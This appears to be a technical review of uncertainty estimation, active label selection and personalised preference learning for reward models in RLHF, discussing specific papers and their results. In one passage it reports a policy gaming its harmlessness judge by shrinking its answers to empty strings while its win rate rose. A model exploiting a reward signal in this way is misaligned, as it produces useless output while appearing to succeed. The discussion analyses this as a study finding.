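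The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as the researchers then used for each model, so much of the advantage of a good starting model may come from the additional comparisons. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

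Overstating a model's confidence can raise its ranking score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.37. If it reported being confident about all 100 pairs, its score would be 0.40, even though it would be confidently wrong five times as often. A high score can therefore come mostly from accuracy.

The calibration results are a more direct test. The average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was usually less than 0.10, and the frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.04 on average. One exception was the ensemble of small networks, whose bounds became much less reliable on the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

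These results do not confirm that the Laplace posterior has the right width. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights w out of the formula for H to save computation, and this omission counts each comparison as at least four times as much evidence as it provides. It also sets the bounds at half a standard deviation for the Laplace method and at two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout. The researchers therefore chose the scales of the uncertainties, whereas the formula μ − σ²/(2β) requires σ² to be right in absolute terms.

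*RewardUQ* did not use any of the models to train a policy. RewardBench contains responses selected in advance, whereas training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Uncertainty estimates that track the reward model's error on RewardBench may therefore fail to track it on the responses a policy produces during training.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence about unfamiliar data. Their model estimates the reward gap g between two responses and then divides it by

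u = √(1 + λ × posterior variance),

where λ is a scaling factor and the variance is larger for pairs unlike the training data. With g = 2 and a scaled variance of 8, u is 3, and the predicted preference falls from 0.88 to 0.66.

The model was trained on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset and tested on two reward-model benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its uncertainty was higher on the benchmarks than on the training data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The relationship was statistically very clear, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, but such small values partly reflect the size of the benchmarks and do not show how steeply accuracy fell.

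Xu and colleagues use a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger language model. The reward model judges the pairs of responses where its uncertainty is low, and the stronger model judges the rest after writing out its reasoning. The method counts only epistemic uncertainty, because a better judge cannot settle a question on which people are evenly divided. For the same number of calls to the stronger model, this gave more accurate preferences than sending it pairs at random, and better results in policy training.

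A better judge can make a much larger difference than any of the penalties. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style misleads many reward models, a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was right 78.9% of the time when Xu and colleagues used it as the judge. It is much slower because it writes out its reasoning for every pair, so a developer training a policy has reason to use it only for pairs where the reward model is unsure.

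## Language-model experiments on choosing which labels to collect

A posterior can also reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy. If people label random pairs of responses, many of their answers only confirm what the reward model already predicted. With a posterior, the developer can instead collect labels for pairs on which plausible reward models disagree.

### Disagreement between plausible reward models

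Suppose an ensemble of reward models represents the posterior, and its members fall into two equal halves. For three pairs of responses, the table shows the probability each half might assign to a person preferring response A.

| Predictions of the two halves | Average | Variance | Expected information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
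| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.002 | 0.03 bits |

When every member predicts an even split, a label gives no reason to favour one member over another. When half the members predict 0.95 and the other half predict 0.05, a single label multiplies the odds between the two halves by 19. When the predictions are 0.99 and 0.90, the members agree that A is better and disagree only about how much, so a label would change little.

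A developer who picks the pairs with an average prediction closest to 0.5 cannot distinguish an even split among raters from a dispute between reward models. The variance of the predicted choice probability can. The rule is to ask about the pair that maximises

Var_z[P(A preferred to B | z)],

where z runs over the members of the ensemble. This is the epistemic term in the variance formula from *RewardUQ*. It depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to one member's scores for a prompt has no effect. Two identical responses have a variance of zero, which means the rule avoids the pointless questions that Sadigh and colleagues' criterion allowed.

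Choosing which labels to collect is about as old as modern RLHF. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* recounts that Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, and that this made performance worse in some tasks.

### Fixed random prior networks

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the variance rule to a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. The reward model starts from the same network, which turns a prompt and response into a list of features. There are 100 pairs of small networks, and each pair calculates its own score from these features. One network in each pair is a prior network, whose random weights never change, and the other trains on the labels. The pair's score is the sum of their outputs.

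The random networks make the members disagree before any labels arrive. For example, if one prior network scores A 2 points above B and another scores it 2 points below, the two members predict that people will choose A with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 (ignoring the trained networks' own random starting weights). If people then choose A in 73% of labels on similar pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, the trained networks learn corrections of −1 and +3, and both members predict 0.73. The labels don't train the networks to make such corrections for kinds of pairs that nobody has labelled, so the members still disagree about those pairs.

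Each prior network therefore acts as one draw from a prior over reward functions, and the 100 sums approximate draws from the posterior. The approximation is rough because the members share labels and features, so they can make the same errors, as in other ensembles. But the method increases the number of parameters by only well under 5%.

For each batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm goes through these steps:

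1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The ensemble predicts a choice probability for each of the 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm calculates the variance across the 100 members.
3. The pair with the highest variance goes to the rater.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's scores.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in food is positive or negative. Disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues produced this example with the initial reward model, before it was trained on any labels, so the disagreement must have come from the random networks. These tend to disagree more about responses with very different features, so at the start the rule probably searches more for variety than for gaps in the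 evidence.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Win rates are against the starting model, averaged over 1,000 prompts not used in training.

### Separating online training from uncertainty

Only part of the tenfold saving is due to the posterior. Offline RLHF collects every label on responses from the starting model, then trains the reward model and finally the policy. The new algorithm updates both after every batch, so the labels are always for responses that the current policy might write. Asghari and colleagues compared four versions to separate the effect of these updates from that of the posterior.

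| Version | Source of the responses | Pair sent for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The most disputed pair from 16 |

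Comparing the online and information-directed versions isolates most of what the posterior adds. The information-directed version also has a more complex reward head, but the researchers report that such a head did not improve the other versions. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed version improved especially strongly. The researchers conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring "enormous gains". However, the tenfold figure compares the information-directed version with the offline one, so it measures the combined effect of online learning and uncertainty.

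Even the gain from online training is not due to fresh responses alone. Earlier online algorithms collapsed after a number of batches, so the researchers add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy. The online versions also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, whereas the offline version uses random pairs.

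The larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of the offline and information-directed versions, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each. Extending the curves suggests that a million labels with the new method would match a billion offline. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the offline curve has to extend about 5,000 times beyond the data.

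Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. The tenfold saving was measured, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

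### A simulated human

The rater in these experiments was another reward model, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored each response, converted the difference between the scores into a probability using the Bradley-Terry rule, and made a random choice with that probability. Asghari and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the Gemma model, so the simulated choices should be too complex for the learner to reproduce easily.

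Like most simulated teachers, though, this one makes exactly the kind of errors that the learner assumes. Its labels on disputed pairs are no noisier than its labels on other pairs with the same reward gap. The simulator also judges the final policy, so if it overrates certain phrases, a learner that discovers this with fewer labels will appear more efficient.

The paper deliberately omits some of the details needed to reproduce its results. Other groups have had less encouraging results with related methods.

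### Random pairs as a strong baseline

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied label selection for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If that policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), then

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

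The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. Training adjusts them so that the implied rewards predict people's choices under Bradley-Terry.

The researchers used an online version of DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses. Their active method first picks the prompts with the highest response entropy, those the policy answers least predictably. Among these prompts, it picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The baseline picks pairs at random and gets the same number of labels.

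The policies were four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. Model judges, rather than people, gave the labels during training. They ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5, and the same judge also measured the win rate against the starting model. The researchers tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policies lost general ability. Some results follow, averaged over three runs, with the win rate first and then the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

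| Task and judge | Policy | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% / +0.5 | 66.4% / +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% / +1.2 | 61.5% / +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% / −12.4 | 97.4% / −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% / −1.6 | 72.0% / −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% / +0.1 | 49.0% / +0.1 |
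| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% / +1.1 | 43.9% / −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. Its win rate was higher in all six settings with judges from the GPT-5 family, by 3 to 19 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern pretrained model already writes varied and relevant answers, so random pairs of those answers are informative enough.

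On the harmlessness task, active selection avoided the large losses of general ability that occurred in some policies trained on random pairs, which may be an advantage. For Gemma-2B with a safety-focused judge called Beaver, training on random pairs changed accuracy by an average of −9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 28 points and the other two barely changing. Active selection did not reliably prevent such losses elsewhere, as the last row of the table shows, and with only three runs per setting, a single large loss can strongly affect the average.

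A high win rate could also be misleading. In one run with Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Beaver scored the empty answers well because they were harmless, and choosing different pairs to label would not correct that.

Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends largely on the price of a label. Three more minutes of computing is expensive compared with scores from a small reward model, but might be cheap compared with a batch of answers from doctors.

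### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments use different baselines. Oh and colleagues compare active selection with random pairs from the current policy, which matches the online baseline in Asghari and colleagues, not the offline one. A method could save many labels compared with offline training but far fewer compared with random online pairs.

They also measure different kinds of uncertainty. Response entropy is high when the policy could answer in many ways, as with a request for a poem, even if the reward model predicts exactly which poems people like. Oh and colleagues' entropy estimate also sums over tokens, so prompts with long answers tend to rank higher. Choosing the largest difference in implied reward then favours pairs whose label the policy can already predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 4 gives one answer a 98% probability of being preferred. None of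 this requires a posterior over rewards, so the negative result does not directly test the variance rule.

The lack of a separate reward model may matter as much. In DPO, a labelled pair has to be both worth labelling and useful for training. Asghari and colleagues can use different pairs for these two purposes. They request a label for the most disputed pair, but about three quarters of the pairs that train the policy come from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, including responses to prompts with no new label. A label that improves the reward model can therefore affect training on many other responses. They also tried methods without a reward model, but these were not competitive with their online algorithm.

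There is evidence that selection can help even with DPO. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested several selection rules on mathematics and science problems, collecting 300 labels in each of four rounds from GPT-5, which could consult reference answers. One rule combined high entropy with low confidence about which response is better, whereas Oh and colleagues favoured large margins. With Llama3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% with random selection and to 39.4% with the combined rule. On a set of physics problems, Qwen3-4B reached 44.1% with random selection and 52.5% with the combined rule.

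The combined rule's advantage over random selection mostly disappeared where the model was already good at the task. Qwen3-4B started at 88.4% on GSM8K and finished at 93.6% with random selection and 94.6% with the combined rule. On harder mathematics, where it started at 69.2%, random selection did slightly better. This fits the suggestion that strong pretrained models leave less room for selection to help. These problems also have correct answers, so the labels are much less noisy than opinions about an essay would be.

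### Informative questions and useful training pairs

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the difference between a good question and a good training example more directly. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote responses. An ensemble of small networks on fixed features predicted each response's reward and estimated how uncertain each prediction was. A selection rule then chose two responses, and a large language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

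The researchers used the resulting labels to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a policy with DPO. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows improvements over that model, in points on a 100-point scale. The policy column shows the average across four benchmarks, and the reward-model column shows results on RewardBench 2.

| How the method picks a pair | Policy | Reward model |
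|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| The best response in each of two posterior draws | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The best response in one draw and the worst in another (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's response against a 0.6-billion one's (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

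InfoMax is the closest of these to the variance rule, since it picks the pair with the widest range of plausible choice probabilities. It produced a worse policy than random selection did. Its reward model scored 1.9 points higher, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points on that benchmark as insignificant.

Choosing two responses that both appear excellent, which is close to the posterior sampling behind Dueling Posterior Sampling, also did worse than random selection. In the regret theorems, a learner does better by showing people good behaviour while it learns. These experiments instead aimed to collect a dataset for training another model, and two excellent responses give that model little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select pairs with a large expected gap in quality, did much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their labelled pairs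 outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match those trained on the full dataset collected without active selection.

The posterior was probably not the main reason the policy improved. DeltaQwen gave the best policy without using a posterior. It also needs no judge, because it always records the larger model's answer as the preferred one. However, its reward model was weak, and it did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two related algorithms. The posterior methods were more reliable across these tests, which is an advantage if a developer doesn't know in advance how a dataset will be used.

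Selecting large gaps did not help in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, possibly because all the candidates there came from a single policy, while the 30 models differed greatly in ability. Generating so many responses takes a lot of computing, and the judge in these experiments scored all of them in advance. Selection therefore reduces the number of labels a developer would need to buy, but not the total cost of the experiment.

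### A small reward model with a Laplace posterior

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* uses a Laplace posterior over the reward model's last layer to choose which pairs of responses to label. It picks the first response by posterior sampling. It picks the second by combining two scores: the response's strength, with weight α, and the variance of the predicted choice between the two responses, with weight 1 − α. At α = 0, it picks the response that makes the comparison most uncertain.

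The language model was Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards, and another reward model, PairRM, replaced the human. With 1,400 labels and three runs, the trained reward model's accuracy was 56.1% with random pairs and between 57.7% and 59.7% with the five values of α, with the highest accuracy at α = 0.5. With 3,500 labels and a single run, accuracy was 54.9% with random pairs, 58.7% at α = 0 and 63.5% at α = 1.

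All the active settings beat the random baseline, but the evidence is fairly weak. The smaller tests each used 500 prompts, so one run's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from sampling alone. The baseline was also less accurate with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. In the larger experiment, choosing strong rivals gave better results than choosing uncertain ones. The researchers attribute this to exploration becoming less valuable once the reward model is reasonably accurate, but a single run cannot establish that. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether it trained a better policy.

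### Asking only until the preference is clear

A learner may be very unsure how much better one response is while being sure that it is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that further labels on such a pair are wasteful if the aim is to predict which response people prefer. They calculate a confidence interval for the reward gap and ask about the pair with the largest

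half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

This quantity is positive only while the interval includes zero. Suppose one gap is 3 ± 2 and another is 0.2 ± 0.8. A rule based on width alone would select the first pair, even though its interval runs from 1 to 5, so the preferred response is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the pairs −1 and 0.6, so it selects the second. The variance rule would also tend to select the second, because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps and the plausible choice probabilities run from 0.73 to 0.99 for the first pair, compared with 0.35 to 0.73 for the second.

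In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can require far fewer labels than a width-based rule. They show this for d pairs that each depend on a separate feature, where one pair has a small reward gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-based rule needs about d/ε² labels to determine every preference, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

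The rule has a weakness when people are nearly indifferent between two responses. If the true gap is 0.01, people choose the better response 50.25% of the time, and it takes a huge number of labels to establish which response is better. The theory excludes exact ties, but many of the labels can still go to near-ties, where a mistake would hardly matter. The variance rule would stop selecting such a pair once the ensemble's predicted probabilities were all close to 0.5.

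Zhao and Jun tested their rule on real human labels, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained a linear reward on fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and revealed labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives, including random selection. They also used the trained rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They evaluated these choices with two larger reward models, and the results favoured their rule in every comparison, though some confidence intervals included zero.

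People had already provided all these labels, so the experiment tests which of them are worth using. It does not test whether raters would answer newly generated, disputed questions equally well. The researchers also leave open how improvements in the reward model affect the language model trained with it.

### What a trial with real raters would have to show

A convincing trial would run the same online algorithm twice, with the same prompts, number of labels and method of training the policy, but people would judge random pairs in one run and the most disputed pairs in the other. If both runs included the affirmative nudge and chose training pairs in the same way, the difference between them would measure the value of uncertainty alone. People who had not provided training labels would then compare the final policies without knowing which was which. Separate judges matter because a policy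 may have learned to exploit the original raters' habits.

The trial would also need to measure how reliably people answer disputed questions. Reward models may disagree about a pair because it is unfamiliar, but also because it is long, technical or subtle. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, a label with a 10% error rate provides 0.53 bits of information, and one with a 30% error rate provides 0.12. If the error rate rose from 10% to 30% on disputed questions, each one would have to be more than four times as useful in other respects to compensate. Asking several people about each pair in a sample of disputed and other pairs would show how much the error rates differ. It would also show whether disputed pairs attract errors that raters share, which the variance rule treats as information about the reward.

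Collecting fewer labels helps only if it saves money and time. A disputed pair may take longer to read, so the trial should report hours of work as well as labels. Waiting for people also slows the algorithm down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, which would be 13 days of continuous work if each round took an hour. Zhao and Jun use batches because updating the model after every answer is often impractical. Larger batches reduce the waiting, but the choice of questions is then based on less recent answers, and a batch may contain many versions of the same question.

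To detect a modest benefit, such as a true win rate of 55% rather than 50%, the final test needs about 800 independent judgements at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. It also needs several training runs of each version. The collapses that Oh and colleagues observed show how much one unlucky run can change the result.

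## Language-model experiments on learning one person's preferences from few labels

The labels in a large preference dataset usually come from many people, each of whom gives only a few. For example, *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses 26,876 comparisons by 1,391 people, or about 19 each, from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. Adding more raters provides no direct evidence about what any existing rater wants, but it does provide evidence about how people differ, which can serve as a prior for each person.

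### A prior from other people

Let θ measure how much a person likes detailed answers. In a hierarchical model, each person's θ comes from a population distribution, here a Gaussian with mean μ and variance τ². Each of the person's ratings equals θ plus noise with variance σ². The population distribution is the prior for a new person. After n ratings with an average of ȳ, the posterior mean is

ωȳ + (1 − ω)μ, where ω = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

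The population therefore counts like σ²/τ² imaginary ratings at μ, much as α and β count imaginary labels in a Beta prior.

If the population mean is 0, the variance between people is 1 and the noise variance is 4, the population mean counts as much as four of a person's ratings. One rating of 2 then gives an estimate of 0.4, and four ratings averaging 2 give an estimate of 1. If the variance between people were 4, the population mean would count only as much as one rating, and the same four ratings would give an estimate of 1.6.

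A developer can estimate μ and τ² from the other raters' data, an approach called empirical Bayes. Raters' averages vary partly because people differ and partly because each average comes from only a few noisy ratings. Subtracting the expected noise variance from the total variance of these averages gives an estimate of τ². With thousands of raters, this estimate can be accurate even if no rater has given enough ratings to determine their own θ.

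*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets up the same problem for comparisons. Each type of person has their own reward parameters, drawn from an unknown population distribution, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The numbers above still apply approximately. A Bradley-Terry label on an evenly matched pair gives about as much information about the reward gap as a rating with noise variance 4. If the gap has variance 1 across people, knowing the population distribution gives about as much information as four such comparisons.

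### When one reward has to fit everyone

Most reward models ignore who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed the consequences in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and its users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else.

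If 80% of users vote against including the information, the Bradley-Terry model fits the split with a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. The gap would be the same if every user had the same mild preference and answered against it one time in five, so the minority's answers are treated as mistakes. But if the 80% are high-income users who each gain 1 from leaving the information out, and the 20% are low-income users who each gain 10 from including it, then including it is better by an average of 1.2 per user.

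Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on random pairs, the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning a comparison with the others. Averaging over people in this way is harmless when individual departures from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every option, but it fails when one option matters a great deal to a few people.

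Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average utility from anonymous comparisons. Recording who gave each label would not fully solve this, because comparisons alone still do not show how strongly each person feels. A hierarchical model can learn what each person prefers, but the developer still has to decide whose preferences the final policy should serve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate as possible goals. Giving strong preferences more weight also carries a risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

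They propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of rewards, whose spread represents disagreement. They trained it on a dataset in which half the labels favor the more helpful response and half favor the more harmless one, with no record of which is which. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25.1% of cases. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can detect that people disagree about a response but can't determine which side a particular person is on.

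### Unreliable raters or different preferences

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single reward for everyone and let reliability vary:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x)[r(A) − r(B)])).

Here x is information about the rater, such as age, and s(x) is the rater's rationality level, which the method learns together with the reward. Raters with similar x share the same few parameters, so the method can estimate the reliability of someone who has given very few labels. The method has no prior and produces confidence intervals instead of a posterior.

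When Liu and colleagues simulated raters with 200, 400 and 600 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true parameters between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. However, the intervals' average width was 2.5 with 200 labels and 1.3 with 600, while the true parameters lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Even with 600 labels, a typical interval would be too wide to tell whether a parameter was positive or negative. The researchers also apply the method to real language-model data.

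A model with a single reward can account for a minority taste only as low reliability. Suppose most people like long answers, and those who prefer short ones are mostly from one age group. The best-fitting reliability s(x) for that group may be negative, and each of their votes for a short answer then counts as evidence that the long one is better. The method therefore suits questions with a correct answer, where expertise varies, better than questions of taste.

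### Inferring a person from a few comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a separate reward function. One network takes a few of a person's labelled comparisons and returns a Gaussian distribution over a vector z that represents the person. A second network takes z and a response and returns a reward. Training uses variational inference, as in MAVRL, with a prior over z.

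The language experiments used simulated users. In Pets, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. In the other datasets, each user judges answers by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores from UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy for reward models based on GPT-2, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | One reward for everyone | Variational preference learning |
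|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs that divide the users | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed, so a model that ignores the user could hardly do better than guessing. When there are only two users, they disagree on every remaining pair, so one correct answer is in principle enough to identify the user. Real people differ in many more ways. The method still outperformed the alternatives when 25% of a user's answers were flipped, and it fell to the level of the ordinary model at 50%, when the answers contained no information. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they invented users because realistic datasets of diverse opinions did not yet exist at scale.

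*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a simpler approach called low-rank reward modelling, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method learns a small set of reward functions from many annotators and represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of those functions. A new person's labels then have to determine only the weights.

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) avoid retraining. Their reward model takes N labelled examples along with the new prompt and two responses, and returns a Beta distribution for the probability that the first response is better. The mean is the usual logistic function of the difference between two scores, and a second output sets how concentrated the distribution is. Training balances fit to the labels against the KL divergence from a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior, with a weight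 of λ/N on the divergence. The network doesn't add up the example labels as in the exact Beta update, because the examples concern other prompts.

For a single training pair, the best possible output is Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), where N is the number of examples and λ is a training setting. The researchers chose λ = 0.1, which gives Beta(11, 1) for one example and Beta(81, 1) for eight. An exact update on one label would give Beta(2, 1). The width of the posterior therefore depends partly on λ, so it is not a reliable measure of how much the examples reveal about a person.

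On RM-Bench, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the new model needed dozens of examples to match it. The new model's advantage is that the examples can change how it judges answers. When the researchers reversed the labels in the examples, it followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs, even when that meant preferring more harmful answers.

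The prior contributed to this flexibility. In one test, Hong and colleagues flipped the preference in a fraction of the examples, then measured the gap between that fraction and the share of new pairs on which the model followed the flipped preference. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for a version trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 for one with a Beta output but no pull towards the prior, and 0.10 when the pull was added.

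But this test assumes that the flipped examples express part of what the person wants. If 30% of the examples are flipped, a perfect score requires following the flipped preference on 30% of new pairs. If those examples were mistakes, a good learner would follow the preference in the other 70% on almost all new pairs. The examples came from benchmarks, not from particular people, so the experiment can't show which assumption is right for real raters.

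### Ratings from real people

Raj tested the hierarchical model on real individuals, using ratings from 0 to 100 by 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. A shared reward model scores every response, and a separate straight line for each rater converts these scores into ratings. Each line's slope and baseline shrink towards the population's values according to the formula for ω. The table shows the root-mean-square error in predicting held-out ratings.

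| Method | Error in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

On average, most of the improvement came from fitting each rater separately. Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. With shrinkage, separate lines beat the single line at five or more ratings, but without it they needed 20 just to match the single line. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the single line. If the variances were right, shrinkage would do at least as well on average with any number of ratings, so the weights for such small samples were probably wrong.

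In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the gain from Raj's method fell to 5.9%, while P-GenRM, which groups users into learned types, reached 8.1%. Raj's method reduced error by 9.7% on harm ratings from 100 other people, but by only 0.5% on a dataset of five-point preference judgements, where a formula based on the Gaussian model had predicted 18%. That failure matters because RLHF mostly uses comparisons.

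A prior based on demographic groups would probably add little. Of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with raters' baselines, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

Shrinking only the baseline gave 7.5 of the 8.6 points of improvement, so the method mainly learns how generously each person rates responses rather than which ones they prefer. Changing the baseline or applying a positive slope doesn't reorder the responses, so accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3%. The method therefore cannot learn that someone prefers short answers if the shared reward model scores long ones higher.

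### The pull towards the majority

A population prior pulls estimates for unusual people towards everyone else's, most strongly for those who have given the fewest labels. Raj points out that these people may disproportionately come from underrepresented groups. The usual reply is that the pull fades as a person gives more labels. The table uses the earlier example, with a person whose true value is 2, two standard deviations above the mean.

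| Ratings | Weight on own ratings | Average estimate | Squared error with the prior | Squared error of own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 36 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

With one rating, the prior improves the estimate even for this person, because a single rating is noisy. With two ratings, the prior makes the estimate somewhat less accurate, but the loss is small by 16 ratings. Using the population mean alone would give a squared error of 4 regardless of the number of ratings. In this model, for the 84% of people within about 1.4 standard deviations of the mean, estimates that use the prior are more accurate on average than estimates from their own ratings alone, however many ratings they give.

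The PRISM data suggest a similar speed. The fitted variance between raters' baselines is 115.7 and the residual variance is about 552, so the population average gets as much weight as about 4.8 of a person's own ratings. A person's own ratings would get 56% of the weight after six ratings and 97% after 144, the fewest and most ratings per person in the data. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, and recommends a separate check on minority raters when a decision depends on unusual views.

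The reply does not apply to people who use a system without labelling anything, since their estimate stays at the population mean. It also requires a prior that gives some probability to the person's true preferences. Suppose a developer replaces the Gaussian with two user types, at −1 and 1, which have the same mean and variance. One rating of 2 then gives an estimate of 0.46, and four ratings averaging 2 give 0.96, much like the Gaussian. But the estimate can never exceed 1, so a person whose true value is 2 will be underestimated however many labels they provide. Low-rank reward modelling has the same limitation for anyone whose preferences are not a weighted sum of the learned reward functions.
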